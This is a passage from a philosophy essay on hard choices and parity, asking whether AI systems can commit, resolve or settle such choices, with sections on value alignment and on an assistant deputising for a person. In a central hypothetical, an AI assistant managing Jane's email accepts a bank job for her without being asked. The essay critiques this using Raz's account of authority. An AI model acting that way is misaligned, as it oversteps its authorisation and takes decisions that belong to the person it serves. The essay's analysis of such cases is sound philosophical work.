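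Goodman also argues that if people could leave hard choices to AI, they could leave it the hard choices that arise in designing AI, such as what counts as fair. Suppose an algorithm recommends job applicants, and 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are qualified. If it recommends exactly the qualified applicants, it makes no mistakes about either sex, so it meets a standard of fairness that requires equal error rates. But it recommends 50% of the men and 30% of the women, so it fails a standard that requires equal chances of a recommendation. An algorithm that recommended equal shares of men and women would have unequal error rates, unless it ignored qualifications. He cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that three other conditions of fairness are also incompatible in general.

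Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par, and that only people, "as moral agents", can commit to one. Delegating such a choice, he writes, is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable". But two incompatible standards need not be on a par, because one may be better for the purpose, as equal error rates might be for hiring surgeons. Goodman also relies on people having respectable arguments for different conceptions of fairness, but they could equally be disagreeing about which conception is better. He does not apply the small-improvement test to the definitions themselves. Even if the definitions are on a par, he assumes in his example that machines cannot commit and does not show why.

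### Does a machine lack a will?

Chang tells Cherwell that machines cannot exercise the power to commit for us. Her theory supports this, but it also implies that Jane's sister cannot commit for Jane. The sister can still make commitments of her own, so a machine's inability to commit for us does not show that it cannot make its own.

Laitinen and Sahlgren make the stronger claim that a robot may end up doing one thing rather than another, but has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy that others should respect. On their view, its actions therefore create no reasons, unlike a person's promise or contract. Its designers cannot easily make up for this. If they program a delivery robot to prefer one of two routes that are on a par, the robot faces no hard choice between them, because its settings already rank them. It may still face a hard choice when the rejected route gets slightly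 better.

They assert their claim about the will more than they argue for it, since they do not say how we could find out whether a machine had a will. Chang deliberately leaves "willing" undefined, which makes it hard to show that a machine can will something to be a reason, and almost as hard to show that it can't.

Wang offers a more definite ground for doubt. Suppose a driver could arrive a little earlier by accepting a 50 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. A human driver refuses because of the danger. Driving software might refuse just as reliably, but Wang denies that it responds to a reason. He holds that responding to reasons takes *intentionality*, the capacity to have thoughts about things, and that no known AI has it. If he is right, no existing machine can commit in Chang's sense, because it has no reasons to add to. His argument depends on what intentionality requires,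 which he does not discuss in detail.

The Resolution Problem rests instead on Wang's view that resolving a hard choice means going from no preference to a preference through deliberation, and changing oneself in the process. Sartre's student would have remade himself by deciding to fight, but not by tossing a coin. An agent that picks at random, or switches to a single weighting, selects an option without resolving the choice. People resolve such choices by moderating their desires, reconsidering their aims and changing their priorities, and Wang says that no known technology lets an AI agent change its objectives in a comparable way. He relies on expert opinion for this claim and admits that it is hard to prove that no such technology exists. Some experimental systems do modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but they do so through learning procedures that people designed for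 their own purposes.

That last point cannot be enough, because Jane did not design the way she learns either. She inherited her brain, and her parents taught her what to admire. They may even have raised her for a purpose, such as taking over the family bank. None of this prevents her from committing to painting. Wang says that people who revise their aims usually do not answer to any higher being, but a novice who has vowed obedience to an abbot can surely still commit to a friend.

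The fact that humans design AI systems would be a stronger objection if the design determined what the system chose. Suppose engineers want a travel program to favour architecture, and they adjust its training until it announces a commitment to architecture whenever two cities are on a par. The program would only be carrying out the engineers' preference. Jane's parents never had that much control over her. But engineers could instead train a program to notice hard choices and stand by whatever it settles on, without rewarding any particular choice. They would then have given it the ability to commit without deciding what it commits to, much as parents do when they teach a child to make up her own mind.

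A critic will ask what settles the choice in such a program. If a random number does, the program has only picked, and if some earlier leaning does, it has followed a preference it already had. The question is fair, but Chang faces it too, since she holds that nothing guides Jane in willing one fact rather than another to be a reason. Chang can answer that Jane's will settles the choice. To deny the same answer to a machine, she needs to explain what the will is, because pointing out that somebody built the machine is not enough.

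### What a working commitment would involve

Engineers can ask what a machine would have to do to function as a committed person does, even if nobody can say whether it has a will. Suppose some of the travel program's weightings favour Lisbon and others favour Barcelona. The program records that architecture is to count in favour of Barcelona, and it consults this record only when its weightings favour different cities. When Lisbon's price score rises to 8.2, the weightings are still split, so the program follows the record and stays with Barcelona. At 9.2, they all favour Lisbon and the record has no effect. Chang's priority rule treats Jane's commitment to painting in the same way.

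The record is closer to commitment in Chang's sense than to resolution in Wang's. Wang wants the agent to acquire a preference, which for the travel program would mean dropping the weighting that favours Lisbon. Chang distinguishes commitment from a change of desire, and the record leaves the weightings as they were, just as Jane's careers remain on a par as far as her given reasons go.

An observer could not detect the record from these choices alone. A program with a single weighting of 0.5 and 0.5 would also choose Barcelona at 8 and 8.2 and Lisbon at 9.2. To tell a commitment from a fixed preference or a pick, the observer would need to know who made the change, whether it lasts, who can undo it and who is responsible for it.

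| What settles the choice | Who directs the change? | Does it last? | Who can withdraw it? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random number | Nobody | No | Nobody needs to | Whoever set up the draw |
| A single weighting set by engineers | The engineers | Yes | The engineers | The engineers |
| An entry the program makes in its record | The program, through a process that people designed | As long as the record does | The program, if its design allows | For now, the people who run it |
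| Jane's commitment | Jane | Until she withdraws it | Jane | Jane |

Whether an AI system's choice lasts is mostly an engineering matter. A language model that answers afresh in every conversation may recommend Barcelona on Monday and Lisbon on Tuesday, as a coin toss might. If it can store its choice and read it back later, it can be as steady as the travel program. The stored choice would also protect it from the kind of trade in which Jane lost £100, for as long as the choice remained stored.

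Withdrawal is less simple. An entry looks like an instruction if only an engineer can delete it, but it has no effect if the program deletes it whenever it gets in the way. Schaab raised a similar problem for Jane's commitment. A simple program has the opposite problem, because it consults its record automatically and so cannot fail to act on an entry that is still in force. Schaab holds that a reason must be something a person can conceivably fail to act on. A less reliable system might come closer to commitment here, because it could keep an entry and still act against it.

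Accountability is the hardest part of commitment for a machine to supply. According to Schaab, Jane commits by holding herself accountable. A program can report that it departed from its record, but it is hard to see what it would mean for it to owe anyone an explanation. Wang notes that when an agent chooses at random, its internal states no longer determine what it does, which makes it less responsible. He infers that if anyone is ever to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, the agents will have to resolve them. But he calls this a big "if", and most philosophers seem to doubt that AI agents can be accountable at all.

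Chang would probably say that the travel program only treats architecture *as if* it were a reason, the same complaint she makes about Bratman's self-governing policies. This reply works if Jane really creates a reason when she commits. Someone who thinks Jane has only adopted a plan, or come to favour painting, will see much less difference between her and the program.

### Remaking values and keeping them aligned

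A machine that could commit as fully as people do might be harder to control. The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that nobody can align the values of an artificial general intelligence with our own. As Blackman summarises their reasoning in *Existentialist Risk*, a podcast episode with the two philosophers, whoever creates such a system also gives it the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values its makers gave it.

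The argument bears on the Resolution Problem. Wang says that machines cannot resolve hard choices because they cannot remake their own objectives as people do. If engineers gave a system this ability, it could do more than pick, but it could also abandon the objectives they had chosen for it. Similarly, Jane's parents can bring her up to value security, but if they leave her free to reconsider that value, they cannot make sure that she never will.

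Tubert and Tiehen's argument depends on whether general intelligence has to include the freedom to reject one's values. Müller and Cannon (2021), who argue that the standard case for existential risk from AI is unsound, distinguish general intelligence from instrumental intelligence. A system might be extremely good at achieving goals without being able to question them. Tubert and Tiehen's argument would not apply to such a system, but the system also could not resolve hard choices in Wang's sense. And a system that is free to reject a value might still keep it, as many people keep the values they grew up with after thinking hard about them. The argument is therefore more convincing as a case against guaranteed alignment than against alignment itself.

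Wang points out that an agent could resolve hard choices by adjusting its objectives within limits, which takes much less than complete autonomy, though he thinks the line between the two may be very fine. Chang's priority rule suggests where to draw it. A system could have the power to commit only between options that its given objectives leave on a par, and no power to change those objectives. It could then choose Barcelona for the architecture, but it could not decide to ignore the traveller's budget. This limit depends on the system correctly judging which options are on a par. If its range of weights is too wide, it will treat some choices as open when one option is better.

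Researchers disagree about how dangerous it would be to let an AI system change its values. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) holds that an aligned AI that can change its values is as dangerous as one that cannot, though for different reasons. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that language models are intelligent because they have already absorbed many human values. It argues that the danger would come from systems selected for their ability to grow and reproduce independently of people, which might compete with us for electricity. A travel program that commits to architecture is not a system of that kind.

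Even a well-drawn limit on each commitment does not control where a series of them leads. Suppose a system manages a hospital's budget and may move only between budgets that are on a par. It first moves to a budget with more research spending, then to one that cuts that spending and is slightly worse for patients than the original. Each move satisfies the limit, but patients lose out, just as Jane lost her £100. Petersen's rule, which excludes plans worse than one that was available earlier, would prevent this loss. But over many moves the system could still reach a budget that is no worse than the first and that nobody at the hospital had in mind. Wang worries that people will find it harder to track and interpret a system whose objectives can change. If the system kept its commitments in a separate record and left its weightings alone, the hospital could at least see which commitments had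 led to the new budget.

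## Does an AI system that settles a hard choice take a decision that belongs to someone else?

Suppose Jane has asked an AI assistant to manage her correspondence, and it can read her email, keep her diary and sign documents in her name. A bank has offered her a job and an art school has offered her a place, and both need an answer by five o'clock on Friday. On Thursday, while Jane is still making up her mind, the assistant accepts the bank's offer and gives up the place at the art school. It has correctly worked out that the two careers are on a par, so it has not put her in the worse one, but she never asked it to choose her career.

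The assistant did not need to commit to anything to settle Jane's choice, since it could have drawn a random number. A system that can only pick, rather than commit, can still settle a choice for someone else, so Jane's position is the same whether or not machines have wills.

The following argument is for the claim that the assistant had no right to accept. It combines Raz's account of authority with Chang's account of parity, but neither Raz nor Chang states it in this form. A *deputy* is a person or machine that acts for someone else.

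1. A deputy may settle a matter for a principal without asking only if the deputy would follow the principal's reasons better than the principal would, or if the principal has authorised the deputy to settle it.
2. Jane has not authorised the assistant to choose her career.
3. Banking and painting are on a par, so the reasons Jane already has favour neither.
4. If a person's reasons favour neither of two options, a deputy who takes one of them follows those reasons no better than the person would by taking the other.
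5. So the assistant's judgement, however good, gives it no title to choose banking for Jane.
6. So the assistant may not accept the bank's offer without asking her.

Good judgement can still help with many other choices. If Jane had started with a hundred careers, the assistant might have been much better than she was at finding the ninety-eight that would suit her less. It would have no such advantage in choosing between the remaining two, banking and painting.

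### When better judgement gives someone authority

The idea that a deputy's better judgement can entitle it to decide comes from Raz's *service conception* of authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. An authority can give people new duties just by expressing an intention to do so, and it is not obvious how anyone could have a right to do that. Raz answers that a legitimate authority serves the people under it by helping them do what they already had reason to do.

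He turns this into two main conditions, which Placani (2021) sets out in detail in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. One is the *normal justification thesis*. Suppose Jane takes a medicine whose safe dose depends on how well her kidneys work. According to the thesis, the normal way to show that a pharmacist has authority over her dose is to show that she is likely to comply better with her own reasons, such as her reason to stay well, by treating the pharmacist's instructions as binding than by trying to work out the dose herself. The instructions then replace her weighing of the reasons, much as a court's verdict replaces the arguments of the two sides.

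The other condition, the *independence condition*, limits authority to matters on which it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself. On some matters, probably including marriage, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Few people would want even an excellent matchmaker to have the final say. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, thinks the condition is mainly meant to protect autonomy. In Raz's sense, autonomous people partly define what is valuable for them by deciding to take up projects, causes and relationships.

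Jane's assistant seems to fail both conditions. She would comply with her reasons just as well by painting, so following the assistant does not help her comply better. A career is also an obvious example of a project through which people define what is valuable for them. But a deputy can fail one condition and meet the other. If banking were slightly better for Jane, the assistant would have the better judgement, but perhaps she should still decide for herself. If she were choosing between two desserts on a par, the assistant could not help her choose better, but it would hardly matter who chose.

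Jane's case is close enough to the problem Raz started from, although he was thinking of rulers and others who give orders, and the assistant has not given Jane an order. By sending an email, the assistant put her under a duty she did not have on Wednesday, to start work at the bank.

The authorisation part of step 1 does not come from Raz. Some of his critics think that a legitimate authority needs a special bond with the people under it, and Raz considers whether consent could create one. But Kirby explains that Raz gives consent only a marginal role: it can legitimise an authority that would otherwise just fall short. Step 1 gives consent more weight because people routinely authorise deputies to do ordinary things. Whether Jane could authorise the assistant to do this particular thing is a separate question.

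Raz also holds that people must be able to find out, by reasonable inquiry, that an authority meets the conditions. Jane can check the pharmacist's qualifications and record. An assistant could not build a record of choosing correctly between options on a par, because neither would have been the correct one. At most it could show that it was good at recognising such choices.

Placani doubts that people can always know whether Raz's conditions hold, partly because they may be unable to decide whether complying better with reason matters more than deciding for themselves. Suppose banking were slightly better for Jane. She would gain a little by letting the assistant choose but lose some say over her own life, and she might find that neither mattered more. Whether to leave the decision to the assistant would then be a hard choice too, and the assistant could not settle it by appealing to its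 better judgement.

Darwall (2011), whose work Schaab draws on, rejects the normal justification thesis in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, arguing that it offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. An investor might be so brilliant that a saver would be foolish not to follow his every instruction, but it is hard to see how this gives him a right to her obedience. If Darwall is correct, better judgement never entitles a deputy to decide, and the assistant would have had no right to accept the bank's offer even if banking had been the better career. Parity would then add nothing to Jane's complaint, and would be needed only to persuade people who agree with Raz that better judgement can justify authority.

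### What the assistant cannot do for Jane

Suppose that the assistant can commit, and that it wills the bank's security to be a reason to accept the offer. On Chang's theory, only the assistant could gain a will-based reason this way. The two careers are still on a par for Jane, so the assistant cannot defend itself by claiming that its commitment has made banking the better one for her. Jane may well have new given reasons to go to the bank, because there is now a signed contract and a team expecting her, but she might have had the same reasons if her phone had sent the acceptance by accident.

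Jane can still commit to banking when she hears the news, and she may be happy there, but she has lost the chance to commit to painting while the art school was keeping a place for her. In the interview with Cherwell, Chang compares AI systems that force an answer to hard choices with well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a particular person or move to a particular city. None of these need be a bad choice, and if the options are on a par, doing as the parents wish would not be irrational. But a child who listened to them about everything would become the person they wanted and give up some of his or her own agency.

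Queloz, in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on created reasons. He starts from a hope expressed by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that language models can overcome errors in their training data because truths are interconnected. This works well for geography, where anyone who knows that New York is east of San Francisco can infer that San Francisco is west of New York and reject a text that denies it. Queloz argues that truths about values do not support one another in this way. Honesty counts in favour of telling a friend something unwelcome, and kindness counts against it. Both claims can be true, so neither can be rejected because it conflicts with the other, and either choice leaves something to regret. Somebody has to judge which value matters more in the circumstances, and the more often values conflict, the more of these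 judgements people have to make.

Queloz considers whether a machine could make hard choices, using the example of Kaleido, a model designed to represent conflicting values. Given a description of someone lying to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido lists considerations such as honesty and the friend's well-being and scores each for relevance. The score reflects how likely another language model, GPT-4, was to mention that consideration. Queloz accepts that a better model might predict what people regard as relevant, and that its developers could even train it on its users' judgements. But he thinks users would still have to decide for themselves what to do. Someone who asks "What should I do?" may want to know what the relevant considerations recommend, which anyone can tell her. But she may also be asking what, given all that, she is now going to do, and only she can reach that conclusion.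 Even if she resolved to follow every recommendation the model made, she would still have to decide when and how to do so.

Queloz's argument is persuasive about advice, because advice needs someone to act on it. But Jane's assistant signed the contract itself instead of advising her, so the question that only Jane could answer never came up. The argument therefore explains what the assistant bypassed, but not why bypassing it was wrong. It also applies beyond hard choices. Queloz accepts that people would have to reach their own conclusions even if values never conflicted, and claims only that conflicts leave them more to decide.

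### Is Jane any worse off?

The assistant's makers might reply that banking is no worse for Jane than painting, so she has lost nothing and has nothing to complain about.

But people can complain about more than bad results. Suppose Jane thinks that two candidates for the local council are on a par, and a friend fills in her postal vote for one of them. Jane can complain even though the other candidate was no better, because the vote was hers. A career does not legally belong to a person in quite the way that a vote does, so the comparison needs support from the independence condition. Parity also removes the usual excuse for interfering. A guest who hides a drunk friend's car keys can say that he saved the friend from something worse, but the assistant cannot say this, because painting was not worse.

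Jane may also have lost something. If it matters to her to make the choice herself, a job at the bank is slightly worse when the assistant chose it for her than when she chose it. The job may still be on a par with painting, just as it would be if the salary were £2,000 lower. In their reply, the makers overlook this possibility because they compare banking only with painting.

Economists have found evidence that people value making decisions apart from what they gain by it. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) ran an experiment in which some subjects held the right to choose between projects and could keep that right or pass it to another subject. Whoever held the right also chose how much costly effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. The subjects who started with the right stated the minimum effort they would require from the other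 person to hand it over. At that minimum, keeping the right and giving it up should have been equally attractive to them. Each option amounted to a lottery with known prizes and odds. The researchers then separately asked the same subjects how much each lottery was worth to them with no decision attached.

If the subjects had cared only about the money, the two lotteries would have been worth the same. On average, the lottery from handing over the decision was worth about 17 per cent more than the lottery from keeping it. Someone whose own decision led to a lottery worth £10, for example, would have given up the decision only for a lottery worth nearly £11.70. The large majority of subjects put some value on deciding, beyond the money.

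This makes it more plausible that Jane has lost something even though banking is as good a career as painting. But the subjects were not facing hard choices, because the results were all in a single currency. The people in each pair also had partly conflicting interests, so some subjects may have paid to avoid being at another person's mercy. Jane might not feel that way about an assistant with no interests of its own. Valuing a decision also does not make it yours, since a manager can value making decisions that belong to other people.

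### Deadlines, trifles and accidents

Waiting for Jane to decide can cost her money, which is a good reason for the assistant to remind her about the decision but hardly a good reason to make it for her. Suppose the bank sets no deadline but takes £500 off her joining bonus for every week she delays. If she thinks for four weeks and then chooses banking, she loses £2,000. If she chooses painting, she loses no bonus by waiting. The assistant can protect the bonus only by choosing banking for her, and the only reason of hers it could base that choice on is the bonus itself, which is too small to make banking the better career.

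The case is different if Jane is in hospital on Friday, cannot answer, and will lose both the job and the place at the art school at five o'clock. Either would be better for her than neither, so her reasons favour accepting one of them, though they do not favour one over the other. The same is true of an unconscious patient who will die without treatment, when the two available treatments are on a par. Nobody thinks the surgeon should wait for the patient to wake up and choose. In cases like these a deputy does follow the principal's reasons better than the principal would, because the principal would end up with nothing. Step 5 therefore follows only if Jane can decide in time.

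Raz's theory allows this exception. In an example of Placani's, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable slides from the marina, though it could just as reasonably have allowed them. The members need somebody to run the club, and Raz accepts that, within certain limits, an authority's word can be a reason to do either of two contradictory things. On an ordinary Thursday, however, Jane does not need anyone to settle her career for her, because she has until Friday afternoon and the assistant can send her a message.

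Trivial choices are a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose the assistant orders Jane's groceries and finds that lemon sorbet and apple pie are on a par for her. All six steps apply to desserts as well as to careers, so the argument seems to imply, absurdly, that the assistant must ask Jane about every dessert unless she has authorised it to choose them. She may have done so by asking it to do the shopping, but that leaves unexplained why asking it to manage her correspondence did not authorise it to accept a job.

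The independence condition explains the difference better. In the yacht club, a member who is indifferent to inflatable slides has little reason to insist on deciding about them herself, so the condition is easy to meet. It might not be if the decision were an important exercise of her autonomy. Jane has good reason not to spend her evening comparing puddings, and an assistant that orders either one spares her that. Parity explains only why the assistant cannot claim to know better than Jane. Whether a choice belongs to her depends on how important it is for her to make it, and not simply on whether the options are on a par.

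This rescues the argument, but somebody then has to judge which choices are important, and the subject of a choice is not a reliable guide. A chef may care a great deal about which of two desserts goes on the menu. One of Jane's friends may see any job as a way to pay the rent and be delighted if an assistant found her one.

Finally, an accident could have had the same result. If a flood had closed the art school on Thursday night, Jane would have ended up at the bank and made the best of it. Whether a flood or her assistant sent her there makes very little difference to what she should do next. On Monday her reasons for going to work are much the same either way, and the argument doesn't imply that she ought to resign.

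Whether a flood or an AI assistant settles Jane's choice affects whether she can hold anyone to account. Nobody could have delayed the flood, but the assistant's makers could have designed it to ask Jane first. If an AI system cannot answer for what it does, her complaint is against the people who let it sign employment contracts on its own, just as a complaint about a garden sprinkler is against whoever set the timer. It also matters who tosses a coin, because Jane has at least decided how to settle the matter if she tosses it herself, but has decided nothing if the assistant tosses it without telling her.

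### A year of small choices

Suppose now that the assistant makes no decisions about Jane's career but does plan her free evenings. Twice a week it can book either a life-drawing class or drinks with people from the bank. The two are on a par each time, and no single evening matters much, so it would be silly to keep asking her. If the assistant picks at random, she will probably spend about fifty evenings a year on each. But if some setting makes it always choose drinks, after a year she will have spent about a hundred evenings with the bankers and none drawing. Her skill and her friendships, which are among her given reasons, will have changed. Banking may then be the better career for her, although neither she nor the assistant ever chose it.

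She may also have come to like the bankers more. The experiments on choice and liking give this only limited support, because their subjects thought they had made the choices themselves, whereas Jane knows that the assistant chose her evenings. If she does like the bankers more, the reason might be familiarity rather than choice.

Chang's theory suggests that Jane may also form fewer commitments of her own if the assistant makes her choices. Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, argues that people create their value commitments by choosing. One person gives up fancy meals to make full use of an artistic talent, while another puts up with drudgery for a big house and garden, and each settles how much money matters by making such choices. Jane could in principle commit to drawing while the assistant runs her diary, because a commitment needs no particular occasion.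 But people rarely ask themselves how much something matters to them until they have to choose between it and something else, so if the assistant makes all the choices, Jane may never ask.

Chang also warns that AI could be so efficient that people let it make more and more of their decisions, until they forget how to make good ones themselves. She compares this to relying on a smartphone to remember phone numbers and calculate tips. The comparison illustrates the danger but is not evidence that it will happen. Remembering a number is a much narrower skill than deciding well, and people who make fewer small decisions might have more energy for large ones.

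A more definite problem concerns what the assistant could learn about Jane. Like Goodman, Chang doubts that a system can learn what people value by watching what they do, and Jane's diary would be even less informative than most behaviour because it records the assistant's own bookings. A system inferring her values from it would wrongly conclude that she much prefers bankers to drawing, and might then treat this as evidence that she would want the job at the bank.

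A hundred trivial bookings can together settle something that Jane had good reason to settle for herself, so, as with the swaps that cost her £100, it is not enough to look at each step separately. Parents, employers and neighbours also fill people's evenings and shape their values. But if Jane's mother kept inviting the same bankers to dinner, Jane would notice and could decline. She is less likely to notice a pattern in choices that the AI system makes for her.

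### If Chang is wrong

Most of the argument about authority does not depend on whether people can create reasons. It requires only that Jane's reasons favour neither career, and philosophers who think the careers are incomparable agree with that. If people can only pick in a case like Jane's, the assistant has taken no more than a pick from her, but the choice will still shape what she cares about for years, whether or not anything favoured the option taken. Raz says that people partly define what is valuable for them through the projects they take up, and his claim does not depend on will-based reasons. Jane would therefore still have a complaint, though a weaker one than she would have on Chang's view.

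Queloz proposes another alternative to Chang's view. On his account, a person who decides on a career may experience the decision as a discovery about what is important to her rather than an act of will. He thinks only she can make this discovery. That is easy to accept if what matters to her becomes definite only as she deliberates, because until then there is nothing for anyone else to find. But Queloz allows that it may have been fully formed before she deliberated. In that case, a friend who has known her for twenty years might see it before she does, and so might an assistant that has read all her diaries. An accurate prediction would not by itself settle whether the assistant is entitled to act on it.

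The argument is weakest if hard choices are hard because of ignorance. Unless the two careers were exactly equal, one would then be better for Jane, and an assistant that knew which might meet the normal justification thesis. But the assistant can share its knowledge. If it knows that painting would bore Jane within a year, it can tell her, and she can then follow her reasons as well as it can. Its knowledge gives it a reason to sign the contract for her only if she would not believe what it told her, could not understand it or had no time to hear it. Even then, the independence condition might reserve the decision for her. She would also need to be able to find out that the assistant knows better, which would be difficult. People who take one career seldom learn how the other would have gone, so neither Jane nor the assistant could easily check its past advice.

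Schaab's view of commitment supports Jane more strongly than Chang's does. If Jane commits by demanding something of herself and accepting the demand, the assistant has done nothing close to committing for her. Its signature may give her an obligation to the bank, but it cannot give her an obligation to herself to be a banker. Because the obligations Schaab describes can exist even when other reasons settle the choice, Jane might object to the assistant's acceptance even if banking had been the better career.

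## Can a person hand the committing over to an AI system?

Jane's main complaint was that the assistant accepted the bank's offer without being told to choose her career. Suppose instead that she is tired of the question and wants the assistant to deal with it. She might tell it beforehand to choose for her. She might already have committed to a certain kind of life, so that it only has to work out which career fits. It could accept one of the offers and leave her to commit to that career afterwards. Or it could predict which career she would commit to if she kept thinking, and accept that offer. The assistant sends the email in every case, but the cases differ in whether anyone commits, and when.

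### Telling the assistant to choose

People often let others promise or consent for them. A power of attorney is a legal document that authorises one person to act for another. With one, Jane's brother could sell her flat while she is abroad, and she would then owe the buyer the keys. Some legal systems let a stand-in say the vows at a wedding. But in England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets an attorney make many decisions for someone who has lost the capacity to make them, but not vote or consent to marriage for them.

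Chang's contrast between promising and committing in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* suggests that the assistant could not commit for Jane, even if her brother can promise for her. A promise triggers a norm, which can allow for deputies by counting an attorney's signature as the principal's own. When Jane commits, her act of will gives her a reason directly, without a norm that could count someone else's act of will as hers. Similarly, a stand-in's vows can marry an absent groom to the bride without making him committed to her.

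So on Chang's theory, Jane can delegate the selecting but not the committing. If she may toss a coin, it seems she may also let the assistant choose, and once she has told it to, she can no longer complain that it acted without authority. Her instruction needs to be clear, since "deal with the job offers" might only mean "answer the letters". She should also be able to withdraw it, as people can usually revoke a power of attorney, though this won't help much if the assistant signs within a second of being asked.

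Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* argues that when to delegate depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on how much is at stake. That is right about what a deputy can offer, but it leaves out how important it is for Jane to make the choice herself, which is what separated her choice of career from her choice of desserts.

Jane could come closer to delegating the commitment. On Wednesday she might will that the assistant's choice of a career be a reason for her to take it. Chang allows a would-be trapeze artist to make a reason out of a cousin's whim, so Chang can hardly rule out an assistant's choice. If the assistant then chooses banking, Jane has a will-based reason to be a banker that she created herself. But she has committed only to doing what the assistant chose, not to anything about banking, just as she could have committed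 to following a coin toss. If commitments help people make their own rational identities, this one makes Jane someone who does what her assistant decides.

The result is similar if, as Schaab holds, committing means holding oneself accountable. Jane could demand of herself that she take whichever job the assistant accepts. She could perhaps also give the assistant the authority to make demands of her, as people do with a personal trainer. But someone who skips the press-ups their trainer sets is accountable to the trainer, which makes the arrangement more like a promise than a private commitment.

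### Applying a commitment Jane has already made

Suppose that at twenty-five Jane committed to a life in which she would keep learning new things. This is broader than a commitment to one career, but Chang's theory allows broad commitments. Someone committed to Harry may have a reason to give him the $50 he needs for a theatre ticket, even if they never thought about theatre tickets when they committed to him. An assistant that knew about the commitment could send Harry the money without being committed to him itself.

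In the same way, Jane may already have a will-based reason to paint. If that reason, added to her others, means she has most reason to paint, then an assistant that accepts the place at the art school is following her reasons. The assistant does not have to commit to anything, because Jane already has.

*The Normative Power of Resolutions* gives some support to this idea. It holds that resolutions give people reasons, and describes a friend who does yoga at six in the morning because she told herself the night before that she would. She had further reasons for the resolution, such as getting into shape, but they are opaque to her when she wakes up tired and grumpy. If a resolution can still give her a reason then, a commitment could presumably give Jane one while she is asleep and the assistant is answering her letters.

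But the assistant also has to interpret the commitment. Suppose the bank wants to send Jane to Singapore, where she would learn a new language and a trade she knows nothing about. Both careers would then teach her new things, and she may never have decided whether a language matters more to her than an oil-painting technique. If the careers are on a par even in light of her commitment, the assistant faces another hard choice, and it will be selecting again rather than applying what she willed. Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt whether users can supply the missing commitments for a robot that acts with some independence. Their doubt seems most reasonable in cases like this one, which the user never thought about.

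The commitment may also be out of date. People change their plans and values, and following an old instruction can put the old ones ahead of the new. Contracts are partly meant to bind people in this way. A will-based reason, however, lasts only while Jane wills it, and she can withdraw it without telling anyone. If she had tired of new things by thirty-two, an assistant that still relied on its record would be acting on a reason she no longer had. It could ask her from time to time whether she is still committed, but asking her that on Thursday would be much like asking her to choose.

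### Committing after the event

In law, a principal can sometimes *ratify* a contract that a deputy made without permission, making it binding as if she had authorised it from the start. A commitment is not retroactive. Suppose the assistant accepts the bank's offer on Thursday, and the following Monday Jane wills that the bank's security be a reason for her to work there. She has that reason only from Monday. This may not trouble her much, because nearly all of her career is still to come.

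People can commit to what others have selected for them. In some arranged marriages, the parents choose the groom, and the bride commits to him before the wedding or years after it. Her commitment is no less real because she might have committed to another man if her parents had chosen him.

It is harder to tell whether Jane has committed at all. Suppose the assistant tells her on Friday morning that it has accepted the bank's offer, and she presses a button to confirm. She has intentionally approved the choice, but Chang thinks that people can choose something intentionally and still be drifting. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Chang told an audience at Oxford in February 2025 that someone can drift into a relationship with Harry, and intentionally choose to be with him, without committing to a life with him. For that person, Harry is still on a par with Tom or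 Dick.

By this standard, pressing the button doesn't show that Jane has committed to banking. She commits only if she puts herself behind something about it, such as the help she could give her parents, and she might do that on Friday, a year later or never. She is also more likely to drift once the assistant has accepted the offer, because the bank is then what Cherwell calls the "choice of least resistance", and she would have to write an awkward letter to get out of it.

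By Monday the art school may also have given her place to somebody else, and banking may be better than anything still open to her. She can still commit to banking and so add to the case for it, but she is no longer resolving the choice she faced on Thursday, because that requires both offers to be open when she commits.

### Forecasting the commitment

Suppose the assistant has read ten years of Jane's messages and estimates an 80 per cent chance that she would commit to painting. Cheng reports that Chang accepted at the colloquium that machines can predict how people would commit in a hard choice, but held that the values of the machine and the human will still diverge unless the person actually commits.

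The first part of this follows from her theory. We can forecast that Jane will have a certain reason, but she has it only once she has willed it. If you know on Thursday that a friend will promise on Friday to drive you to the airport, he does not yet owe you the drive. Raising the forecast's accuracy from 80 per cent to 100 would not give Jane the reason any sooner.

Even if the forecast is right and the assistant chooses painting, it may later act on values Jane doesn't hold. Chang argues that what people do in hard choices helps determine what they value from then on. Suppose the assistant enrols Jane at the art school and she drifts through the course. In its next forecast, the assistant may assume that she is committed to doing new things and so turn down a dull but well-paid job illustrating textbooks. It would then be acting on a reason she never created, and its later forecasts may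 build on the mistake. The assistant could avoid some of this by recording that it had chosen painting and that Jane had not yet committed.

Even so, a forecast may be the best guide a deputy has when Jane is in hospital and cannot answer before the deadline. If the 80 per cent forecast is accurate, an assistant that follows it has a four in five chance of choosing the career she would have committed to, compared with one in two if it tossed a coin. The forecast does not create her reason for that career, but she can commit to it when she recovers, and following the forecast makes it more likely that she will be willing to.

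### Patients who cannot choose

Medicine already has rules for making decisions for patients who cannot decide for themselves, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two. Under the *best interests* standard, the decision-maker looks for the option that is best for the patient's well-being. Under *substituted judgement*, a surrogate, often a relative, tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that often no option is medically best, so the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits.

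*Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgement combines a question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that the surrogate should decide the same. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports that surrogates answer the question only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is clinically right. The paper begins with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would have wanted artificial feeding to continue.

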